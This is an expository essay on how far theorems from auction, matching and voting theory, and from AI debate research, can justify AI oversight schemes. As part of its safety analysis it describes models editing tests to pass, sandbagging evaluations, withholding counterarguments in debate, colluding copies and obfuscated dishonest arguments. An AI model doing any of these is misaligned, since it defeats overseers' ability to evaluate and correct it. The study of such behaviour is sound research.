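# How Much Weight Formal Guarantees Should Carry in Choosing AI Oversight Mechanisms

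## What a formal guarantee says, and what an oversight mechanism needs

AI oversight means deciding which of an AI system's answers and actions to reward, approve or reject. During training, those decisions shape what the system learns to do, and after training, they determine which of its outputs people act on. Some proposed oversight methods come with a formal guarantee, which is a theorem that the method has some desirable property under certain assumptions, for instance that honesty is the AI's best strategy. Economists have long proved similar theorems about auctions, matching systems and voting rules, and governments, hospitals and companies have used several of these designs. Experience with these designs gives some idea of how much weight such a theorem should carry in choosing an oversight method.

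Oversight is difficult because the supervisor often cannot check the work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks by how a person can supervise them. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do, as in labelling a picture. For others, a person could not perform the task but can recognise a good performance, as with a robot's backflip. For still others, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice without help. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), following Bowman and colleagues, defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

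Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices about data and models, each with several plausible options. It also has to follow rules that its instructions don't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly. Mistakes in the reward are also harmful. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured programming environments, AI systems often edit the tests so that the tests always pass. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task. Some systems that learned to cheat this way later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated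 to code.

A supervisor who cannot check everything has to rely partly on incentives, meaning rules under which the system, or a second system opposing it, does best by revealing the truth.

### Mechanisms and incentives

Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. It specifies what each participant may say or do, and how everyone's choices determine the outcome and each participant's reward. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) quotes the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who pictured every participant sitting at a console of dials, with the settings of all the dials together determining who gets what. The designer chooses how the settings determine the outcome but cannot see the participants' private information, such as what an item is worth to a bidder, how a student really ranks the colleges, or whether an AI knows of a mistake in its own answer.

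A strategy is a participant's full plan for playing the mechanism. Write u(s, r) for the payoff to a participant who plays strategy s while the others play r. A strategy s* is dominant if

u(s*, r) ≥ u(s, r) for every alternative s and every r.

In a Nash equilibrium, each participant's strategy has to satisfy the inequality only for the particular r that the others are playing, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

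An ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, shows the difference. Suppose two bidders each have a value for the item drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100, and each cares only about expected profit. It is an equilibrium for both to bid half their value, so a bidder with a value of 100 bids 50. But if the rival doesn't know the theory and bids 60, that bidder loses an item they could have won with a bid of 61, at a profit of 39. Bidding half is a good reply given a certain belief about the rival, but no bid in this auction is best against every rival.

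A mechanism is strategy-proof if it asks participants for their private information and reporting it truthfully is a dominant strategy for each of them, so no participant needs to predict what the others will do. Incentive compatibility is a broader term, meaning that truthful reporting is a best response under some stated solution concept. In weaker versions, this may hold only if the other participants are truthful too. The distinction matters when interpreting a claim that a scheme "makes honesty optimal", which could refer to either property.

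### The second-price auction

The second-price sealed-bid auction is the standard example. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed it in 1961, though stamp sellers had been using it since at least 1893. *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, proves in a paragraph that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Let v be the bidder's value and p the highest bid among the rivals. A bid above p wins and earns v − p, while a bid below p earns nothing. The bidder's own bid does not appear in v − p, so it affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do.

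The bidder therefore wants to win when p is below v and lose when p is above v, and bidding exactly v achieves both. If p < v, bidding v wins and earns v − p, the most any bid can earn. If p > v, bidding v loses and earns zero, while any winning bid would lose money. If p = v, every bid earns zero. The argument holds however the rivals chose their bids.

For a bidder who values the item at 100, the payoffs look like this:

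| Bid | Best rival bid is 60 | Best rival bid is 80 | Best rival bid is 110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 (truthful) | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 120 | 40 | 20 | −10 |

If the best rival bid is 80, bidding the true value of 100 earns 20 and bidding 70 earns nothing. If the best rival bid is 110, bidding 120 wins the item at a loss of 10. No other bid in the table does better than the truthful one against any rival bid, but in most columns the other bids do just as well. Overbidding hurts only when the best rival bid falls between the bidder's value and the inflated bid, so a bidder could overbid in many auctions before losing money. Vickrey's idea extends to the sale of several items at once, with a more complicated payment rule.

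### Deferred acceptance, approval voting and debate

Deferred acceptance matches two sides of a market without using prices. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley 2013, a reprint of their 1962 article) describes a version for colleges. Every student first applies to their favourite college. Each college puts its best applicants on a waiting list, up to its quota, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. The colleges then choose again from the new applicants and the students already on their lists. This repeats until no rejected student has a college left to apply to, and the lists become final. The result is stable, meaning that no student and college would both prefer each other to what they got. Ranking honestly is a dominant strategy for the side that applies, but in general not for the other side. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* reports that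 Boston and New York City adopted such algorithms to assign school places.

Approval voting lets each voter mark any number of candidates without ranking them, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Marking every acceptable candidate is a dominant strategy for a voter who sees only two grades of candidate, acceptable and unacceptable. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C must decide whether to mark B as well as A. Marking both helps B against C but may cause B to win instead of A, so the better choice depends on how everyone else votes.

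In AI debate, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Each system tries to win. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, without surveying every possible destination. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as a single model arguing for an answer and responding to the judge's questions. Theorems describe what debate can achieve under optimal play, but Irving and colleagues rest its practical value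 on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether that claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

### Four links from theorem to result

A designer who picks one of these mechanisms because of its theorem will get a good result only if four conditions hold. The rules must run as written, the participants must have the goals specified in the formal model, they must find their best strategy, and honest play must produce the outcome the designer wanted.

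Cheating can prevent rules from running as written. A seller in a second-price auction who opens the envelopes, finds bids of 100 and 80, and slips in a fake bid of 99 collects 99 instead of 80. Bidders who expect this are in effect paying their own bids, so bidding honestly is no longer their best strategy. Designers can also apply a theorem to rules it doesn't cover. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to their first jobs, once told students that honest ranking was in their interest. As Li recounts, this was false because the program was then using the version of deferred acceptance in which hospitals propose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) gives an example with four students and four hospital departments. When the departments propose, one student gets her third choice if she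 ranks honestly, but her second if she swaps the last two places on her list. Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li thinks both organisations were honestly mistaken.

Debate has a similar problem. To save human judges' time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. The debaters then try to persuade the predictor. A theorem about the human judge carries over to the extent that the two judges agree, which researchers can measure by showing both the same debates.

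The auction proof assumes that a bidder wants only to maximize v − p. A firm that also wants to drain a competitor's budget, and expects that competitor to bid 150, may well bid 140 for an item it values at 100. A designer can at least start by assuming that firms want money, but the starting point is less clear for AI systems. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat both the preferences and the capabilities of an AI as unknown to the designer. They allow "AI preferences" to mean either the rewards themselves or, as shorthand, whatever coherent pattern of choice the system displays. They point out that, on either reading, the preferences that training produces are often opaque.

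A designer can still prove things in that position, but the results depend on how preferences vary across systems. One of their examples concerns sandbagging, where a capable system pretends during an evaluation to be less capable than it is. If more capable systems are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if she knew each system's capability and bias perfectly. If more capable systems are more biased, asking them about themselves doesn't help, and she can do no better than offer all of them the same set of permitted actions. So the results still need an assumption about preferences, though a weaker one. Debate theorems also need one, which is that each debater wants to win. Two copies of the same model could take turns losing if they shared an aim that mattered more to them than winning.

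Debaters also have to find the best strategy. Li illustrates the difficulty with chess. When White can force a win, the winning line is by definition at least as good as any other, but real players often miss it, even in positions where computers have found it. An AI trained by debate has to find its best strategy through training, and in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe one way this might fail, which they call exploration hacking. A debater fails to try certain moves that would earn a high reward, such as a good counterargument it does not want humans to know about, so training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that this is not happening and say that they do not yet know how to get it. Limits on computing power can also put the best strategy out of reach, for instance when an argument contains a flaw that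 neither debater could feasibly locate.

The type of equilibrium in a theorem affects how hard this search is. Li, Xun and colleagues contrast a dominant strategy with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies to it. Under a Stackelberg debate guarantee, each dishonest debater can be beaten by some reply, but that reply may depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways. With a dominant strategy, the honest debater can follow the same plan against every opponent, and Li, Xun and colleagues say that training toward it is much more stable.

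Finally, honest play may not produce what the designer wanted. When the two highest values are 100 and 20, truthful bidding in a second-price auction sends the item to the person who values it most, at a price of 20. A government that wants that person to have the item will be satisfied, but one that needs revenue will be disappointed. There are usually several stable matchings, and deferred acceptance selects the one that the proposing side likes best. Gale and Shapley favoured the students because they thought colleges exist for students, a judgement that no theorem could have made for them. They also acknowledged that their model was far from real admissions, writing that by the end they had "entered the world of mathematical make-believe". In debate, honest debaters help only if the judge's verdicts reliably favour correct answers, which Buhl and colleagues list among their main assumptions.

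Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, for an AI research agent trained to be honest through debate. A developer would have to defend four claims: that training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, that in such an equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, that the fraction stays small during deployment, and that the setting can tolerate that many mistakes. A debate theorem mainly supports the second claim. The other three need evidence about the training run, the deployment and the setting. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong case of this kind.

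A proof usually derives something about the outcome by assuming that the rules run as written, that participants have the goals the model assigns them, and that they play their best strategy. A track record tests those assumptions, because it shows how real participants, with their own motives and skills, act under the rules as actually run. But it tests them only under the conditions observed. An auction format that worked among small local bidders may fail when a large firm with good advisers enters, and a debate experiment with one generation of models cannot include misleading arguments that only a stronger model would think of.

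A good record can also leave the reason for success unclear. The hospital-proposing match began in the early 1950s and filled essentially all American residencies for several decades, although participation was voluntary and the claim about honest ranking was false. The economist Alvin Roth attributed its success to stability, which gave doctors and hospitals little reason to make side deals. Later simulations, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes, suggested that very few participants in a market of that size could have gained by misreporting anyway.

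AI oversight has no comparable history. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production. The closest method that Li, Xun and colleagues mention comes from large-scale training in mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

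## What has been proved about auctions and voting rules

The second-price auction sells one item. When a seller offers several items at once, a bidder may value a package at more than the sum of its parts, so the rules have to allow bids on packages. The general form of the second-price auction, which covers this case, is called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, after Vickrey and two economists who extended his idea in the early 1970s. Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) set out its theory in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* and try to explain why it is so rarely used in practice.

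### How the VCG auction works

Every bidder n reports a value v̂ₙ for each package. The auctioneer finds the division of the items, x*, that gives the highest total reported value. Bidder n receives their part of that division, x*ₙ, and pays

pₙ = αₙ − Σ v̂ₘ(x*ₘ), summing over every bidder m other than n,

where αₙ is the highest total value the other bidders could have reached if n had stayed away. In other words, each bidder pays for what their presence costs everyone else. With a single item, the winner's presence costs the runner-up the item, so the winner pays the second-highest bid.

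To see why truth is dominant, write out bidder n's payoff, using vₙ for the true value:

vₙ(x*ₙ) − pₙ = [vₙ(x*ₙ) + Σ v̂ₘ(x*ₘ)] − αₙ.

Bidder n cannot affect αₙ, which depends only on the other reports, and so wants the sum in brackets to be as large as possible. If n reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximizes that sum. A false report makes the auctioneer maximize something else, which can't make the sum in brackets larger and may make it smaller. Bidder n therefore can't do better than report truthfully, whatever the others report. If everyone is truthful, the auctioneer allocates the items so that their total value is as high as possible.

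### Two licences for nothing

Ausubel and Milgrom's main example is a government sale of two spectrum licences, with values in billions of dollars:

| Bidder | Value of one licence | Value of both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Bidders 2 and 3 each win a licence, for a total value of 4 billion. Without bidder 2, the other bidders could get a total value of at most 2 billion. With bidder 2 present, they still get 2 billion, because bidder 3 has a licence. Bidder 2 therefore pays 2 − 2 = 0. Bidder 3 also pays zero by the same calculation, so the government gives away licences worth 4 billion.

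If bidder 3 had not bid, bidders 1 and 2 would have tied and the winner would have paid 2 billion, so the extra bidder costs the seller 2 billion. Selling the licences as one lot would have attracted three bidders each willing to pay 2 billion, and Ausubel and Milgrom expect that an ascending auction would have reached that price. They think this weakness alone rules out VCG for most practical purposes.

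The same example, slightly changed, shows how losing bidders can collude. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 each value a licence at only 0.5. If everyone is honest, bidder 1 wins both licences and pays 1. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 2, they win a licence each and pay nothing. Neither could profit by exaggerating alone. If only bidder 2 bids 2, the two still win, but bidder 2 pays 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for a licence it values at 0.5. The theorem covers only deviations by a single participant, so it does not rule out this collusion.

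A single firm can play both parts by registering under two names. Suppose it values one licence at 0.5 billion and the pair at 1 billion. If it bids honestly, it loses to bidder 1, but if it bids 2 billion under each name, it wins both licences for nothing. The auction also distorts decisions firms make before it starts. In the original example, a merger between bidders 2 and 3 would raise their joint payment from 0 to 2 billion, so they would merge only if that made the licences worth at least 2 billion more to them.

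An AI overseer who hands out reward and isn't trying to raise money could accept zero revenue. Collusion and false names are more worrying, because a developer can run many copies of one model. A theorem about what each copy gains by deviating alone does not establish what the copies could gain by deviating together.

All these failures depend on bidder 1 wanting only the pair. Goods are substitutes for a bidder when a higher price for one never reduces demand for another. The licences are not substitutes for bidder 1, who buys both at 0.9 each but neither if the price of one rises to 1.2. If bidder 1 were instead willing to pay 1 for each licence separately, bidders 2 and 3 would each pay 1, and colluding or bidding under false names would no longer be profitable.

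Ausubel and Milgrom prove that none of these revenue, collusion or identity problems can arise if the goods are substitutes for every bidder. If even one bidder may have other preferences, the problems can arise even when every other bidder values a package at the sum of its parts. The substitutes condition is awkward because package bidding is most useful when items are worth more together.

Under weak assumptions, VCG is the only auction of this kind in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, outcomes are efficient, and losers neither pay nor receive anything. A seller who changes the payment formula to raise more revenue in the licence example therefore has to give up one of those properties.

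### Objections that assume rational bidders

Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, does not rank the reasons because their importance depends on the setting. For judging a guarantee, the strongest reasons are those that stop truthful bidding from being a dominant strategy, even when bidders make no mistakes.

Bidding one's true cost in a second-price auction can hurt the bidder after the auction ends. Suppose a builder whose true cost is $100 million wins a government contract with that bid, and the next-best bid is $150 million. The builder receives $150 million. But if the bids are public, the builder must then negotiate with unions, banks and licensing boards that know it has $50 million to spare, and it would have done better to bid above cost. An AI system can sandbag for the same reason. An honest report of its capabilities may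 earn the most reward in the evaluation and still lead to restrictions that the system has an incentive to avoid.

Repeating an auction causes a similar problem. Alice needs one ton of sand before Wednesday and would pay up to $1,000 for it. Bob sells one ton by second-price auction on Monday and another on Tuesday. If Alice expects to get Tuesday's sand for $600, she shouldn't pay more than $600 on Monday. Her best bid on Monday now depends on a forecast of Tuesday's competition, which she wouldn't need if she had a dominant strategy.

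The theorem also fails when bidders have limited budgets. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, bidder A values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion but can bid at most $1.2 billion. Bidder B bids $800 million for one licence, and bidder C bids either nothing or $1.1 billion. If C bids nothing, A does best by winning both licences, and to do so it must bid less than $400 million for a single one. If C bids $1.1 billion, A does best by winning one licence, and must bid more than $800 million for it. No single bid is therefore best in both cases, even though A would pay only $800 million in either and can afford it. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million, and the seller could not have learned this from the bids.

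With 20 items, a bidder also has 1,048,575 possible packages to value, and no known method quickly finds the best division of the items in every large case. An auctioneer who settles for an approximate answer no longer maximizes the sum in brackets, so the proof fails. Even in a single-item auction, a bidder who has to spend effort estimating the item's value may have no reasonable dominant strategy.

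Ties between strategies matter too, since a dominant strategy only has to do at least as well as the alternatives. Suppose bidder 1's value for an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and bidder 2's anything from 5 to 10. When bidder 1's value is below 5, she is sure to lose, so she loses nothing by staying away and will do so if bidding costs even a cent. The seller's expected revenue then falls from 4.58 to 3.33, although nobody has acted against their own interest.

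### Why voting rules cannot be strategy-proof

Most elections involve no payments, and the central theorem about them is negative. Conitzer and Walsh begin *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* with an example of three voters. One votes for a, another votes for b, and the third prefers c to b and b to a. The candidate with the most votes wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. If the third voter honestly votes for c, the result is a tie and a wins, so the voter gets a better result by voting for b, who then wins.

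In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a result about voting rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win, then either one fixed voter always gets their favorite among those candidates, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

*Arrow’s theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof. It first shows that a strategy-proof rule must be monotonic: if a wins, and voters then change their ballots without moving any candidate from below a to above a, a still wins. If one voter's change of this kind shifted the win from a to b, she could gain by voting falsely. If she originally ranked b above a, she would have gained by submitting the new ballot instead of her true one. If she originally ranked a above b, she still does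 after the change, and would gain by submitting the old ballot. It follows that a candidate whom everyone ranks first must win, if that candidate can win at all.

Reny next considers ballots that all rank a first and b last, and raises b to the top of one ballot after another. The winner starts as a and ends as b, so it changes at some particular voter, n. With only two candidates this is harmless, since somebody casts the deciding vote in any majority election. With a third candidate c, Reny can rearrange the ballots, using monotonicity at each step, until n ranks a above c above b and everyone else ranks c above b and a last.

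The steps so far leave only a and b as possible winners. Everyone ranks c above b, so if b won, it would still have to win after c moved to the top of every ballot, which is impossible. Therefore a wins, even though everyone except n ranks it last. By monotonicity, a wins whenever n ranks it first. The same argument gives every other candidate a voter with this power, and it must always be the same voter, since two voters with different favourites can't both decide the winner.

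Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a broader result that also covers ballots that aren't rankings. If rules for turning people's choices into an outcome don't use chance and allow three or more outcomes, they can give every participant a dominant strategy whatever their preferences only if one participant decides the outcome. So if the designer of an oversight scheme with several AI participants and three or more possible outcomes claims that each AI has a dominant strategy whatever it wants, the scheme must use chance or let one participant decide, or the claim is false. Debate theorems can avoid this problem by assuming that each debater wants to win.

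### Ways around the theorem

One way to avoid this problem is to restrict preferences. Suppose a committee is choosing a tax rate, and each member likes a rate less the further it lies from their ideal in either direction. Conitzer and Walsh describe choosing the median ideal as a strategy-proof rule for such single-peaked preferences. If the ideals are 10, 20 and 40 percent, the result is 20. The member who wants 40 gains nothing by asking for 90, and can move the result only by asking for less than 20, which makes it worse for them. But a designer can't make voters' preferences single-peaked, and rejecting ballots that don't fit the pattern would force some voters to lie.

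Voting rules that use chance can be strategy-proof, but only in limited ways. Electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot is strategy-proof, and so is holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn candidates. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, shows that when voters submit strict rankings, every strategy-proof scheme is a random mixture of rules in which either only one voter counts or only two candidates can win. If the scheme must also never elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, the only option is to pick a voter at random and elect that voter's first choice.

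Payments, as in VCG, are the third way. They too rely on restricting preferences, because the proof assumes that everyone weighs outcomes against money at a fixed rate and has enough money to pay. Vickrey pointed out that an agency using such a scheme to buy from sellers and resell to buyers would pay out more than it took in. In AI training, reward can stand in for money only to the extent that the system trades reward against its other aims at a fixed rate.

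### Strategic ballots under approval and ranked-choice voting

Under approval voting, a voter never loses by marking their favourite. The extra mark raises only that candidate's total, so it can change the result only in the favourite's favour. For the same reason, marking one's least favourite never helps. The theory gives no such answer about the candidates in between. Take again the voter who prefers A to B and B to C, and suppose she finds both A and B acceptable:

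| Marks from all other voters | She marks A only | She marks A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 50, B 50, C 30 | A wins | A and B tie |
| A 30, B 50, C 50 | B and C tie | B wins |

She does better by leaving B unmarked in the first case and by marking B in the second. One could call both ballots honest, since neither marks a worse candidate while leaving out a better one. Even so, no single ballot is best for her in both cases, and Gibbard's 1973 theorem implies that no redefinition of honesty would change that.

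Ranked-choice voting, also called instant-runoff voting, asks for a ranking. The count eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one candidate remains. Here is an election with 18 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | Right, Centre, Left |
| 6 | Left, Centre, Right |
| 3 | Centre, Right, Left |
| 2 | Centre, Left, Right |

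Centre has only five first-place votes and is eliminated. Right then beats Left by 10 to 8. If one of the six Left supporters puts Centre first instead, Left has five first-place votes, Centre six and Right seven. Left is then eliminated, and Centre beats Right by 11 to 7. That voter gets her second choice instead of her last because she ranked her favourite lower.

These preferences are single-peaked, so the median rule would have elected Centre with everyone voting honestly. The strategic ballot also arguably improved the result, since Centre beats either rival head to head. Conitzer and Walsh argue that manipulation is still a concern because it favours well-informed voters, uses up effort, and hides how popular the losing candidates really were.

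Ranked-choice voting is not even monotonic, which means that a candidate can lose because more voters rank it first. Suppose six voters rank X first, two rank Y, X, Z in that order, four rank Y, Z, X, and five rank Z, X, Y. Z has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and X then beats Y by 11 to 6. If the two voters with the ranking Y, X, Z move X to the top, Y is eliminated instead, and Z beats X by 9 to 8.

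Under ranked-choice voting, unlike approval voting, listing a second choice can never hurt a voter's first choice, because the second counts only after the first has been eliminated. But supporting one's favourite can backfire under ranked-choice voting, which can't happen under approval voting. The theorems establish these differences but not which matters more in practice.

Computational difficulty is a limited defense against manipulation, though some researchers have hoped to rely on it. Under ranked-choice voting, finding a successful false ballot is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But the difficulty comes from having many candidates, and with three there are only six rankings to try. Conitzer and Walsh describe experiments in which an algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

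### What the designer cannot know

In the ordinary sealed-bid auction, bidding half one's value was an equilibrium because both bidders knew how values were distributed, and each knew that the other knew. Economists call such facts common knowledge. Robert Wilson's 1987 paper *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* argued for studying whether familiar trading rules perform well across a wide class of environments. Li quotes Wilson's description of the subject as "trading rules that presumably are really common knowledge". A designer can publish the rules but usually doesn't know what participants want or what they believe about each other. Under the Wilson doctrine, a mechanism should not depend on these details.

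In Rothkopf's example, a bidder stays away when her value is below 5. A seller who knew that the rival's value was never below 5 could more than recover the lost revenue by setting a minimum price of 5, but if the seller were wrong about the rival, the item might not sell at all.

In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris responded to the general problem by allowing a much wider range of possible beliefs. Their later work with Koh, which treats an AI's preferences as unknown, takes a similar approach.

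Li gives an example where a small change in the rules reduces how much participants need to know. A seller and a buyer each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The seller's best price depends on what the buyer will write, which depends on what the buyer expects the seller to write, and so on. If they instead trade at the seller's price, the buyer does best to write down their true value. The seller still has no dominant strategy, but needs to estimate only the buyer's value, not the buyer's beliefs. Designers of oversight schemes could aim for this kind of simplicity where a dominant strategy for everyone is impossible.

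VCG's rules use only the bids, so they appear to meet Wilson's demand, but the proof relies on facts that the seller can't observe, such as the absence of budget limits and later negotiations. It also assumes that each bidder's value doesn't depend on what rivals know. If several firms bid for an oil field, a rival's low bid may reflect a discouraging survey, and a firm that saw the survey would revise its own estimate. Ausubel and Milgrom note that truthful bidding is then no longer a dominant strategy.

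### What a proof can settle by itself

Impossibility theorems are useful to a designer because they rule things out without an experiment. A ranked ballot with at least three possible winners, no element of chance and no dictator cannot be strategy-proof for all preferences, so nobody needs to test a new one for that property. The result is secure because Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, formalized a proof for checking by computer. The paper also discusses gaps in earlier published arguments.

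The counterexamples can also be used to test oversight schemes. An evaluator can let two losing participants coordinate, enter one participant under two names, repeat the scheme with memory between rounds, or attach later consequences to an honest answer. A scheme whose proof covers only isolated participants in a single round may fail any of these tests.

Under certain assumptions, theorems can give some information about how common opportunities for manipulation are. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random false ballot from a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Conitzer and Walsh describe a later extension to any larger number of candidates.

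They also report that, for a large class of rules and under some assumptions about how votes are distributed, a coalition can almost never change the result if its size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, and almost always can if it grows faster. The square root of a million is 1,000, so a fairly small organised group could matter in a large election. But real voters' preferences are far from random, and an opportunity to change the result has no effect unless somebody notices it and acts on it.

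## What has been proved about AI oversight schemes

The main theorems about AI debate come from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory solving a problem takes. The theorems concern how hard a question two strong debaters can settle in front of a weak judge, and how much work the honest debater has to do.

### Debate between all-powerful opponents

Complexity theorists call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge working alone can answer only questions that can be solved in polynomial time. If an AI proposes a solution and the judge only has to check it, as with a completed sudoku, the judge can handle a class of problems called NP. Letting a second AI attack the proposal may widen the range again, and so may each further reply.

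Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. For each such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer after a polynomial number of debate steps, provided both debaters play optimally.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170, with 95 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. The true figures are 95 and 73, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to split that half too, and after about ten halvings she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred halvings are enough, and the judge still only has to do some addition and test one number.

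Bob can do this only because he knows the true count in each half. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that never errs, rather than a human. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theory of debate is more reassuring about repeated play than the theory of auctions. Because one debater's win is the other's loss, playing many debates in a row does not change optimal play, whereas repeating a second-price auction can make truthful bidding a mistake.

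### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges, many of them about physics questions. Dishonest debaters found ways to win, so the researchers changed the rules. Some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a separate copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued after the statement.

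The researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain a few flaws, where both debaters know that a flaw exists but neither can find it. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two unknown primes. Quick tests show that it has factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none by saying that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. If the debate continues into smaller ranges, almost every range the judge inspects has no factor in it.

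The judge can't reject all such arguments, because honest ones may look the same. An honest debater might present a long proof that the quick test works, and a dishonest opponent can reply that some step must be wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones in this case, since factoring is known to be hard, but they found no such clue in their physics debates.

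They also described how a debater can obfuscate. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong, argues for the claim, and repeats. After ten rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer can expect to have about five false claims to build on.

The 2018 theorem was correct, and Irving and others had already pointed out that optimal play might require too much computation. The experiments showed that people could often construct cases where it does, in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could support trust in an argument only if the argument was small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong.

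### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more time than it takes to produce the argument, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

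Complexity theorists split such a guarantee into two parts. Completeness means that an honest defender of a true claim can win against any critic. Soundness means that an honest critic can defeat any defender of a false claim.

The theorem needs two AIs because it treats human judgment as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. A single AI can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE if the problem has an exact mathematical definition. That result fails when the computation can query a black box, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two AIs compete instead.

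Another version allows for disagreement among human judges by having Alice state the probability that a person would approve each step. Suppose she is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one because she estimates a 3/4 probability that a rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

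The theorem for this version assumes that if none of these probabilities is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer being "yes" changes by less than Kδ, for some modest number K. The number of judgments needed to settle one dispute grows with K², and is about 20 million when K = 1 with the constants printed in the protocol. The researchers also wrote a computer-checked proof of this theorem, with somewhat different constants, mainly to learn the proof language Lean.

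The main limitation is having to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a software change, where Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The original form of debate was attractive because debaters could go straight to the disputed part.

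### Estimating where the flaw might be

The 2025 protocol goes back to splitting claims into sub-claims, but Bob now gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, which is easier than finding the false one. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a person judges the last one directly. Alice earns reward when Bob's figures turn out to be wrong in the direction she named, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

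Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way at the next level, he will be off by about 1 point. Her reward is proportional to the error, so she gains very little from hiding the flaw.

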